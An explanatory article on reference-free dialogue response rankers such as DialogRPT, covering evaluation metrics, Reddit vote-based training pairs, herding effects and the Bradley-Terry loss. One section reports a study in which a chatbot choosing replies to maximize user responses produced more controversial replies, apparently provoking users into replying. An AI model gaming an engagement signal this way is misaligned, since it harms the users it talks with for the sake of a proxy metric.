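# Coherence rankers trained on human feedback as judges of dialogue responses

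## What is a response ranker, and why judge replies without a reference?

A response ranker is a language model that takes a conversation and a possible next reply and gives the reply a numerical score. Sorting replies by score ranks them from best to worst. Developers use rankers to pick the best of a chatbot's draft replies, and researchers use them to grade chatbots without paying people to read the output. The best-known rankers are the DialogRPT models from Microsoft Research, described in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Gao, Zhang and colleagues made them by fine-tuning a language model of about 355 million parameters, which means training it further for a new task. They used 133 million pairs of replies, most from the discussion site Reddit.

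The models' code repository, Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, has an example of the first use. The chatbot DialoGPT generated several replies to the line "Can we restart 2020?", and the one it assigned the highest probability was "Yes, we can." A ranker for upvotes gave that reply a score of 0.302. It gave the highest score, 0.431, to a less probable reply that began "I think we should go back to the beginning".

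### One context, many good replies

Grading is harder than picking because a conversation seldom has one right continuation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. One friend asks what to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The first answers, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot replying to the same suggestion writes, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are acceptable, though they share no words and only the second accepts the suggestion. "Which one?" would also be acceptable. Researchers call the existence of many valid replies to the same conversation the one-to-many problem.

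It is a problem because the usual way to grade machine-written text was to compare it with a reference, a model answer that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, does this by counting n-grams, which are runs of n words. For each n from one to four it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference (P₁ to P₄). The score is the geometric mean of these shares, multiplied by a penalty b for short candidates:

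BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼

If any of the four precisions is zero, the whole product is zero. The Turing reply shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0, as gibberish would. Many implementations add a small constant to avoid exact zeros, but that hardly helps with chat. In Liu and colleagues' data, only four replies scored above 10⁻⁹ on BLEU-4.

This is less of a problem in translation, since a sentence has fairly few reasonable translations. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) make that point in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, and use a variant of the movie example to show that BLEU also ignores context. Suppose the reference is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" and the chatbot writes "Nah, let's do something active." Both replies make sense if a friend has just proposed a movie. If the friend had instead asked whether the speaker had heard of any good movies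 lately, the reference would still fit but the chatbot's reply would not. The BLEU score would be the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues tested this in practice by asking 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. The volunteers saw five replies to each of 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of technical help for the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best overlap metric, BLEU with runs of up to two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the raters (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation fell to 0.20 when the team deleted punctuation and stopwords such as "the", so a good part of this modest agreement came from words that carry little meaning. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the raters, including metrics that compare the meanings of words instead of their spelling. Two random halves of the raters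 agreed with each other at about 0.95. A hundred replies per corpus is a small sample, but Lowe and colleagues found an even lower correlation, 0.04, for the same version of BLEU on 4,104 Twitter replies.

Overlap scores are also easy to game. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) used Topical-Chat, a corpus of conversations about interesting facts, and answered every context with the same string of the corpus's ten most common tokens, such as "i", "the" and a full stop. This fixed reply scored 25.6 on F-1, another overlap score, 3.6 points more than a neural chatbot trained on the corpus.

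### Dropping the reference

More references per context would help, but Mehri and Eskenazi consider it infeasible to cover the space of good replies that way. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that people have to write and check each reference, and open-ended tasks like dialogue need many. In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) give another reason to judge replies without references, which is that a live conversation has none.

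*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) defines a metric as a function f(c, r, g), where c is the context (the turns of the conversation before the reply), r is the reply being judged and g is the reference. The metric is reference-free if c and r are enough to compute it. A response ranker is a reference-free metric trained on comparisons between a better reply and a worse one, called the negative. The easiest negative to obtain is a reply drawn at random from another conversation. Ito and colleagues point out that many reference-free metrics need training data in place of the references that older metrics needed.

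Judging replies without a reference requires a definition of "better". "Me too!" fits the remark "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), but it is a generic reply that would fit almost any other statement of taste. Gao and colleagues therefore distinguish relevance, or coherence, which is how well a reply fits its context, from engagingness, which is how likely it is to draw a positive reaction from other people. Published examples for two of their models show the difference. On the model card for Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-human-vs-rand*, the relevance ranker gives "Me too!" 0.631, a little under the 0.754 for "Can you tell me how it works?" and far above the 0.027 for an off-topic line about a basketball player. On the card for Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-updown*, the upvote ranker gives "Me too!" only 0.111, compared with 0.613 for the offer of a free textbook.

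Human raters also separate the two qualities. Mehri and Eskenazi had dialogue researchers rate replies from 1 to 3 on whether they were a valid continuation of the conversation (context) and, separately, on whether they were dull or interesting. In PersonaChat, a corpus where people chat in the role of an invented persona, one chatbot averaged 2.49 for context and 2.29 for interest. A second scored lower for context, at 2.18, but higher for interest, at 2.56.

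### How researchers test a ranker

Pairwise accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of pairs in which the ranker gives the better reply the higher score. A ranker that gets three out of four pairs right has an accuracy of 0.75, while random guessing averages 0.5.

Hits@k uses a longer list, which mixes k real replies to a context with n wrong ones, called distractors. The score is the fraction of the real replies that the ranker puts in the top k places. For example, if there are two real replies and two distractors, and the ranker puts the real ones first and third, Hits@2 is 0.5. Guessing would score k/(k + n) on average, which varies widely between tests. Gao and colleagues used as many distractors as real replies on Reddit, where guessing would give 0.5, and 19 distractors to one real reply on other corpora, where it would give 0.05. A score of 0.6 is therefore only a little better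 than guessing on the Reddit test but much better than guessing on the others.

Their Reddit test also allowed a comparison with reference-based metrics, because each context had more than five real replies and some could serve as references for the rest. BLEU on single words reached 0.651, and BLEURT, a metric trained to compare sentences, reached 0.714. The relevance ranker reached 0.886 without a reference. That is a large lead, but the test suits the ranker because both the distractors and the negative examples in its training were random replies.

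Researchers report a ranker's agreement with human ratings as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, while Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Suppose raters give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a ranker gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The order is the same, so Spearman is 1. Pearson is 0.90 because the jump to 0.9 keeps the points from forming a straight line. If the ranker had swapped the top two replies, Spearman would have been 0.8.

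It matters a good deal what the researcher correlates. At the turn level each data point is a single reply; at the system level it is a whole chatbot, with its scores averaged. The following invented example has two chatbots and two replies from each:

| Reply | Rating by people | Score by ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, first | 5 | 0.7 |
| Chatbot A, second | 4 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot B, first | 2 | 0.1 |
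| Chatbot B, second | 1 | 0.3 |

The ranker gets the order wrong within each chatbot, and its turn-level Spearman correlation is 0.6. Its averages still put A above B, so its system-level correlation is a perfect 1. Averaging hides errors on single replies, and a perfect score is easy to get with few systems. Mehri and Eskenazi's own metric had a turn-level correlation of 0.42 with overall quality on Topical-Chat and a system-level correlation of 1.0, but the system-level figure comes from only five sources of replies: four settings of one chatbot and a human writer. They advise using the metric to tune a system, not to claim that one method beats another. Someone who wants to pick the best of ten drafts or filter out bad ones needs the turn-level figure.

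Raters do not fully agree with each other either. In the same study, pairs of raters correlated at 0.72 on the overall quality of Topical-Chat replies, so 0.42 looks less bad than it would if raters agreed perfectly.

### From ratings to random replies to votes

Liu and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that a model could learn from data to evaluate replies, taking the context as part of its input. They also said this might be no easier than building a good chatbot, but several groups went on to try it.

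Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM, a neural network, to predict people's ratings of Twitter replies, but it still took a reference as input. Its correlation with raters on unseen contexts was 0.43, far above BLEU's, but ratings cost money and a new kind of conversation may require new ones. *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) avoided training on ratings. It combined a reply's similarity to the reference with the score of a network trained to rank the real reply above a random one. The combined score correlated with raters at up to 0.49 on replies that a retrieval system had picked from a Chinese forum. Taken alone, the network reached 0.43 without using the reference, while similarity to the reference reached only 0.32. Tao and colleagues also addressed the worry about difficulty, arguing that a model that only scores a reply is easier to train than one that has to write it.

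In 2020 two groups introduced metrics that use no reference at all. Mehri and Eskenazi's USR combines a language model's estimate of how natural the wording is with scores from models trained to tell the true reply from a random one. MAUDE, by Sinha and colleagues, was trained on a wider set of negative examples, including machine-written replies and real replies with their words shuffled, dropped or repeated.

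Both take the reply that a person actually gave as the good example, even if it was dull. Mehri and Eskenazi had themselves criticized an earlier evaluator, which learned to tell human replies from machine ones, for assuming that all human replies are perfect. DialogRPT, which followed a few months later, avoids this assumption in three of its five models by comparing human replies with each other. Gao and colleagues ranked these replies by the votes and answers they had already received from Reddit users. The other two models compare a human reply with a fake one.

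| Model | What a higher score predicts |
|---|---|
| updown | The reply gets more upvotes |
| width | The reply gets more direct replies |
| depth | The reply starts a longer thread |
| human_vs_rand | The reply belongs to this context and is not a random human reply |
| human_vs_machine | A person wrote the reply, not a chatbot |

Researchers have used one of these rankers, the relevance ranker human_vs_rand, as a coherence metric. In *Learning to Generate Prompts for Dialogue Generation through Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write prompts that push a chatbot towards a given emotion or topic, and they used the ranker's output probability to measure the coherence of the chatbot's replies. DialoGPT averaged 0.749 without a prompt and 0.393 with prompts for new topics, after brief training on those topics. Su and colleagues attribute the lower score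 to the chatbot having to bring up the topic whether or not it suited the conversation. For emotions, which are easier to work into any reply, the average was 0.654.

Su and colleagues describe DialogRPT as a ranker fine-tuned on human feedback. This is true of the DialogRPT family, but the relevance ranker they used was trained on labels that show only which reply was real, not which one people liked. Yeh and colleagues, who compared 23 metrics, describe DialogRPT as an ensemble of several models, so the "DialogRPT" figures in their tables are not figures for the relevance ranker.

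## How do votes and reply counts become training pairs?

A Reddit discussion has the shape of a tree. The opening post is the root, comments branch off it, and further comments branch off those. Users can vote each comment up or down. Gao and colleagues treat every comment as a reply, and its context is the path from the root down to the comment it answers. They take three counts for each reply:

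- Width is the number of direct replies it received.
- Depth is the length of the longest chain of comments below it.
- Updown is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

Their example is a tree of seven posts:

```
u0  opening post
├── u1  17 upvotes, 3 downvotes
│   ├── u3
│   │   └── u6
│   ├── u4
│   └── u5
└── u2  Updown of 2
```

Comment u1 has three direct replies (u3, u4 and u5), so its Width is 3. The longest chain below it runs through u3 to u6, so its Depth is 2. Its Updown is 17 − 3 = 14. Comment u2 answers the same post, but nobody replied to it, so its Width and Depth are both 0.

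Across Reddit, Width and Depth have a Spearman correlation of 0.86, partly because a comment with no direct replies cannot have a chain below it, so both counts are zero. Updown correlates much less with either, at 0.35 with Width and 0.33 with Depth. Gao and colleagues suggest that many people who like a comment feel an upvote is enough and don't reply. A comment can therefore be well liked without starting a conversation, which is a good reason to train a separate model for each count.

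### Why raw counts mislead

Vote and reply counts depend heavily on how many people saw a comment, which is a problem for the simplest approach, training a model to predict the counts themselves. A small fraction of Reddit's threads receive most of the votes and replies. A dull comment in a busy subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums) can collect more of both than a good comment in a quiet one. Early comments in a thread also do better than later ones. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, though popular posts often get thousands, which leaves many comments with almost no readers.

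Placement alone can make a big difference to a post's score. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, measured this on Hacker News, a site for technology links that works much like Reddit. A link enters the site's main ranking once its score passes a threshold, and the page it lands on depends partly on what else is there at the time. Stoddard compared links that entered with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Their median final score was 35 if they landed on the first page, 5 if they landed on the second, and 4 if they landed on the third.

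People also copy each other's judgments, which researchers call herding. In the classic demonstration, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people to a website where they could hear and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

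In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, and the same song could succeed in one world and flop in another. Both effects grew when the researchers sorted the songs by popularity, which is roughly how Reddit sorts comments. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among the independent listeners, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, another music-market experiment, with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

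Two experiments tested herding on comments. MIT News describes one, published in 2013 by Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral, who randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. A comment with an artificial positive rating was 32% more likely to get a favorable rating from the next person who saw it, and its average rating ended up 25% higher. An artificial negative rating attracted more negative ratings, but users' corrections outweighed them.

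Glenski and Weninger used a program that randomly gave Reddit comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote, then recorded their scores four days later. Across 96,486 comments, an upvote did not significantly raise the average final score, while a downvote cut it by 37.4%. This is the reverse of the pattern on the news site. The Reddit result is more relevant to DialogRPT, which was trained on Reddit comments. But all the comments in the experiment came from posts that were rising on the front page, and votes may have different effects in quieter threads.

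None of this makes votes worthless. Stoddard tried to estimate how well they track quality, defined as the score a link would get if every link were shown to the same number of users without any social signals. The estimate comes from snapshots of Reddit and Hacker News taken ten minutes apart. In Stoddard's model, the expected number of votes for a link in one interval is

exp(p + q + a × age + b × log S)

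where p is the effect of the link's position on the page, q is the appeal of the link itself, S is its current score, and a and b are fitted weights for age and score. Fitting the model to many snapshots of the same link in different positions separates p from q.

Gao and colleagues cite Stoddard to show that posts of similar quality can end with very different scores. That is correct, but Stoddard's main conclusion was that popularity reflects quality better than expected. The Spearman correlation between estimated quality and actual score ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 over five subreddits, and was 0.80 on Hacker News. These figures are limited here because they describe links, not comments, and leave out links that disappeared before drawing enough votes to study. On Hacker News, only about 1,500 of 5,000 submissions reached the main ranking.

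### From counts to pairs

Gao and colleagues deal with these problems by training the model to predict which of two replies did better, which is an easier task. They use four rules to choose each pair.

Both replies in a training pair must answer the same context. This controls for differences between subreddits and between threads, because a dull remark in a huge thread is never compared with a clever one in a tiny thread.

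The second rule is that the two replies must be no more than an hour apart. This limits the head start either can have.

The winner must also lead by a minimum amount, both in the count itself and in percentage rank among the replies to that context. Without a minimum, one stray vote could decide which reply is labeled better. There are two thresholds because the counts have a long tail, so a lead of twenty votes is large in a small thread but trivial between two comments with thousands of votes each.

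Finally, a reply with more downvotes than upvotes can be the loser of a training pair but never the winner. This rule matters most for Width and Depth, since an obnoxious comment can easily draw more answers than a sensible one.

It is unclear whether the minimum lead affected training. Gao and colleagues list it among the criteria for constructing pairs, which suggests that it applied to the training set. In the code repository, Microsoft Research sets the minimum at 20 for Updown and 4 for Width and Depth, with a rank gap of 0.5, but explains that the purpose is "to only validate on less-noisy samples (not applied to training)". The one-hour limit applies to both training and validation. The repository documents how to run the released code, so it is probably the better guide to the data used in training.

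In the example tree, comment u1 beats u2 by 12 on Updown, 3 on Width and 2 on Depth. According to the repository, the pair could go into all three training sets, but its margins are below all three minimums for validation. The repository's test commands use the same minimums, so DialogRPT's accuracy on held-out votes is measured on fairly clear cases. The model would probably be less accurate on pairs like u1 and u2.

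The rules leave several confounders in place. Within the one-hour window, a comment posted 50 minutes before its rival may already be at the top of the page in a busy thread. The rules also don't prevent herding, since one early downvote can sink a reply even if its rival appeared in the same minute. Longer comments tend to get somewhat more feedback, and the rules don't match replies for length. Gao and colleagues accept that social influence and unequal visibility may still affect the pairs, which is partly why they paid judges to compare machine-written replies.

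### How many pairs carry feedback?

The five models have separate training sets:

| Model | Pairs (millions) | What makes one reply the winner |
|---|---|---|
| width | 22.3 | More direct replies |
| depth | 25.1 | A longer chain of comments |
| updown | 40.7 | A higher net vote |
| human_vs_rand | 40.7 | It is the real reply, and the other is random |
| human_vs_machine | 5.3 | A person wrote it, and DialoGPT wrote the other |

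The sizes add up to 134.1 million, slightly more than the total of 133 million that Gao and colleagues give. They call the whole collection "human feedback data", but only the first three sets compare replies by votes or reply counts. Those sets hold 88.1 million pairs, or about 66% of the total.

In the remaining 46 million pairs, votes at most help choose the winning replies. For human_vs_machine, Gao and colleagues used only highly rated human replies as winners. For human_vs_rand, the repository's instructions are to reuse an existing dataset, such as Updown, and replace the losers with random human replies. That would explain why human_vs_rand and Updown are the same size.

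The number of pairs also overstates the number of separate human judgments. Ten replies to one post can form up to 45 pairs, and the same two comments can appear in all three feedback sets. The training pairs come from Reddit in 2011 and 2012 and the test pairs from 2013, so the models learned what Reddit users rewarded at that time. The work is now harder to repeat because the scripts for extracting the data stopped working when the Reddit archive they relied on went offline. Microsoft Research suggests using the archive's API instead.

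### Letting the later comment win

Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023) handles posting time differently. It has about 385,000 pairs of comments, all of them answers to questions or instructions in 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Its makers reason that if the earlier comment has the higher score, the cause may simply be that more people saw it. If the later comment has the higher score despite the shorter exposure, readers presumably preferred it. They therefore keep only pairs of the second kind. (One line in the dataset's description has the rule backwards, with the winner written "no later than" the loser, but the introduction and the data fields both have the winner coming second.)

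The following invented cases show how the two approaches differ, assuming that the comments pass all the other filters:

| First comment's score | Second comment's score | Time between them | DialogRPT | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 minutes | First wins | No pair |
| 15 | 40 | 45 minutes | Second wins | Second wins |
| 15 | 40 | 6 hours | No pair | Second wins |

DialogRPT could be wrong in the first row, because 45 minutes of extra attention might account for the lead. SHP avoids that error but discards every pair in which the earlier comment really was better. It also doesn't remove herding. The Stanford team notes that Reddit scores are public and influence later voters, so independent votes might have produced different winners. The winner may not be the more accurate answer either, since most comments cite no source.

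SHP also gives some evidence on the disputed minimum lead. The Stanford team trained a language model on pairs from the cooking subreddit. They then trained it only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs from any post. The smaller set gave better accuracy on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and they saw no real downside. This suggests that DialogRPT might have gained from applying its minimum lead in training too. But the team also limited the number of pairs per post, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the wider margins.

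They also found that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, predicts preferences poorly in an unrelated one, such as one about cars. This suggests a limit on how well votes can teach a general sense of quality. Each community has its own idea of a good answer, and a larger dataset, such as Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* with between one and ten million examples, does not by itself change that. DialogRPT's same-context rule prevents comparisons between communities, but its model must still fit all their tastes with one set of weights.

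### When more replies mean a worse conversation

An angry reply and a grateful one add equally to a reply count. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when a chatbot optimizes for such a count. The study used 3.1 million messages that the chatbot BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023, along with the users' messages. Pang and colleagues inferred the quality of BlenderBot's messages from what the user did next, without explicit ratings. Their signals included whether the user replied at all, whether the reply had at least 20 words, and whether it was joyful and had at least five words.

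For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier of about 355 million parameters, the same size as a DialogRPT model, to predict the signal from the conversation and the chatbot's message. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies to each context, and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared that reply with BlenderBot's ordinary reply. GPT-3.5 labeled the replies for bad behavior, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

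| Signal used to pick replies | Wins minus losses against ordinary BlenderBot (points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replied | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User wrote a joyful reply | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Crowdworkers did not rate the chatbot any better when it chose replies likely to keep the user talking, and more of its replies were controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking people into answering once more. Choosing replies likely to draw long answers from the user improved the replies overall and did not change the share of controversial ones, but it raised the share of unfriendly ones as much as the first signal did. The joy signal halved the share of controversial replies and still did better overall than the ordinary chatbot.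 Each system was judged on only 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, could be chance. The first signal's rise in controversial replies, from 34 to 49, is harder to dismiss.

The "user replied" signal closely resembles Width, the number of people who answered a comment. Depth resembles the number of turns the user went on to write, a signal that Pang and colleagues tried but dropped because their classifier predicted it correctly at most 59% of the time.

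DialogRPT is partly protected against rewarding provocation, unlike the "user replied" signal, because Reddit users can downvote a provocative comment, and a comment with more downvotes than upvotes cannot win a pair. But a divisive comment with slightly more upvotes than downvotes and a long argument underneath can still win on both Width and Depth. A high score from the Width or Depth model predicts that people will reply, and they may well reply because they are annoyed.

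## How does a ranker learn a score from pairs?

Each training pair consists of a context, a winning reply and a losing reply. The label records only which reply won, but the trained ranker has to score a single reply without comparing it to another.

### From text to one number

For example, the context might be "I love NLP!", with an offer of a free textbook as the winner and "Me too!" as the loser. The software joins the context to each response, with a marker between them, and splits each of the two resulting strings into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same network then processes each string separately.

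Gao and colleagues started from the medium-sized version of DialoGPT, which has the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 and was already trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. The model computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each token, using only that token and the ones before it. The ranker computes its score from the last token's list because only that list can reflect the whole context and reply. An added output layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results into a single number, h, which can be positive or negative.

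The score that users see is the sigmoid of h, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

s = σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

The sigmoid turns an h of 0 into a score s of 0.5. It doesn't change the order of the replies, since a higher h always gives a higher s.

Training adjusts the new output layer and the rest of the network together, 354.8 million parameters in all. (The paper gives the network 12 layers, which must be a slip. Twelve layers of this width would hold about 204 million parameters, and the released models have 24.)

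The settings in Microsoft Research's repository limit the context and reply to 50 tokens combined, and the software cuts any excess from the front. A 30-token reply therefore leaves about 20 tokens for context, and a 50-token reply leaves none. If the two replies in a pair differ in length, the model may score them using different amounts of the same conversation. The released network can read up to 1,024 tokens, so it will accept a long dialogue, but it was not trained to rank replies in one.

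The models trained in batches of 256 with a learning rate of 0.00003, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters. Training continued until the loss on 1,024 validation pairs stopped improving. Gao and colleagues report that this took about 70 hours per model at 0.33 million pairs an hour, or roughly 23 million pairs in total. That is enough to cover the 22.3 million Width pairs about once, but only a little more than half of the 40.7 million pairs for Updown or human_vs_rand.

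### The loss is a model of tournaments

The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For one pair it is

L = −log [ e^(h⁺) / (e^(h⁺) + e^(h⁻)) ]

where h⁺ is the winner's number, h⁻ is the loser's, and the logarithm is natural. The fraction in brackets, called a softmax, is the probability that the model assigns to the actual result. The loss is near zero if the model was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong.

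The loss has to include the losing reply's score as well as the winner's. If it only rewarded a high score for the winner, a model could minimize it by giving every reply a high score, without learning to tell good replies from bad ones. Gao and colleagues call the contrast between the two replies crucial for this reason.

The fraction is much older than language models. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a way to rank players from the results of their matches. As *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains, it gives each player i a strength wᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

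wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

A player twice as strong as the opponent wins two matches in three. If a reply's strength is w = e^h, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes the fraction in DialogRPT's loss. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(h⁺) then gives

P(winner beats loser) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h⁺ − h⁻))) = σ(h⁺ − h⁻)

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), reward models, which score the answers of AI assistants, are usually trained with the same loss.

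A tournament ranking estimates each player's strength from that player's own matches. A new reply has no past comparisons, so the ranker has to compute its strength from the text. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the statistician Springall proposed in 1973 that a player's ability could be a weighted sum of the player's features. DialogRPT's output layer also computes a weighted sum, but the network learns the features.

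Suppose the textbook offer gets h = 1.2 and "Me too!" gets 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the textbook offer a probability of winning of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37.

Training then changes the parameters to reduce the loss, and the ranker learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. For this pair, training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, each in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the scores had been swapped, the model would have given the winner a probability of only 0.31. The loss would have been 1.17 and the push 0.69, more than twice as strong.

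### The level of the score is left open

Now add 5 to both numbers, or subtract 5 from both:

| Change | h, winner | h, loser | Probability of winning | Loss | Score, winner | Score, loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Add 5 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Subtract 5 | −3.8 | −4.6 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

The loss is the same in every row because the difference is always 0.8, but the scores a user would see range from about 0.01 to above 0.99.

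Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known problem with such models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the added amount can also differ between contexts. A ranker could add 5 to the score of every reply about cooking and subtract 5 from the score of every reply about football without changing its loss on any pair. Training determines the differences between the scores of replies to the same context, but not the overall level of those scores.

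This makes the scores hard to read as probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, the textbook offer's score of 0.613 is its probability of beating an imaginary reply whose h is 0, and the loss doesn't determine how good that reply would be. Microsoft Research's model card describes the updown score as a prediction of how likely a reply is to get upvotes, which makes 0.613 look like a 61% chance of upvotes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same warning about reward models and advises adding a calibration step when an application needs real probabilities.

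The difference between two replies' h values gives the predicted probability that one would beat the other. The card's scores are 0.613 for the textbook offer and 0.111 for "Me too!", and undoing the sigmoid turns them back into h values of 0.46 and −2.08. The difference is 2.54, and applying the sigmoid to it gives a probability of 0.93 that the textbook offer would win the pair.

Averages over many contexts are riskier, even if two chatbots reply to exactly the same ones. In this invented example, chatbots A and B each answer two contexts:

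| | A, h | B, h | A, score | B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Context 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| **Average** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Context 1 with 5 added | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| **New average with context 2** | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Chatbot A has the higher average score until the shift in context 1, which does not change the loss but puts B ahead. The sigmoid is nearly flat at high values, so A's lead in context 1 almost disappears, and B's lead in context 2 gives it the higher average. If h is averaged without the sigmoid, A still leads by 0.1, because both chatbots answer the same contexts and the added 5 cancels. Averaging h or counting each chatbot's wins would therefore be safer. Averaging h would not help if the chatbots answered different contexts.

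The relevance ranker uses the same loss, so the problem also affects the coherence averages that Su and colleagues reported. If both averages came from the same contexts, the problem would be unlikely to explain the drop from 0.749 to 0.393. A gap of a few hundredths would be much weaker evidence of a difference in coherence.

### Does the level carry any information?

The loss does not fix the overall level of the scores, but that level need not be random, because the same network scores every context. A feature that helps a reply rank above the alternatives in one conversation will probably raise scores in others.

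In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings of single answers. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers to prompts, differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but about zero percent of the variation in the human ratings. By this measure, the differences in the models' score levels from prompt to prompt look like noise.

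But the result was different in a second test, which used HelpSteer, an older set in which average ratings do differ between prompts. The researchers pooled the answers to 378 prompts, four per prompt, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept answers had average helpfulness ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 out of 4, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then removed the levels by subtracting from each score the average that the model gave to a separate batch of answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the order within each prompt, but the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairs, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33.

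So the levels helped identify prompts with better answers, even in models whose loss did not require this. The study did not include DialogRPT, whose levels may be less useful because it is much smaller and learned from votes.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not show which model picks better answers from a whole pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the target was slightly more accurate at ordering answers to the same prompt (0.761 against 0.753), but the model with it picked a better set from the whole pool, by 0.118 rating points.

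An easier fix is to choose a level by convention. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of (h⁺ + h⁻)² to the loss, which pulls the two numbers in each pair towards an average of zero. In the worked example, the square is 2.56 before the shift and 134.56 after it, so the shift now increases the loss. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a widely used training library, recommends a multiplier of 0.01 but leaves the feature off by default. DialogRPT's loss has no such term. The fix is limited because it pulls the numbers for a pair of excellent replies and for a pair of terrible ones towards the same average.

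Eisenstein and colleagues needed a common level because they were combining several reward models. They note that the median of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own level. Gao and colleagues also combined several models, but without setting a common level.

### Combining the rankers

The three feedback rankers never saw a machine-written reply in training, so a high score from them says little about whether such a reply makes sense. Gao and colleagues wanted to rank chatbot replies, which should be both human-like and well liked. They split that goal into two parts with the standard rule for joint probabilities:

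P(preferred and human-like | c) = P(preferred | human-like, c) × P(human-like | c)

Here c is the context. The feedback rankers estimate the first factor, since their training covered only replies that people wrote. A classifier trained on human and fake replies estimates the second. The final score for a reply r is

s_prefer(r | c) = π₀(r | c) × [ w_W s_W(r | c) + w_D s_D(r | c) + w_U s_U(r | c) ]

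where π₀ is the human-likeness score, the three s terms are the Width, Depth and Updown scores, and the w terms are weights, which Gao and colleagues could fit to human judgments.

Multiplying the two scores penalizes a low score on either one more than adding them does. Suppose a garbled reply scores 0.1 for human-likeness and 0.9 on the weighted feedback, while a sensible reply scores 0.5 and 0.4. Adding would rank the garbled reply higher, 1.0 to 0.9, but multiplying ranks the sensible one higher, 0.20 to 0.09.

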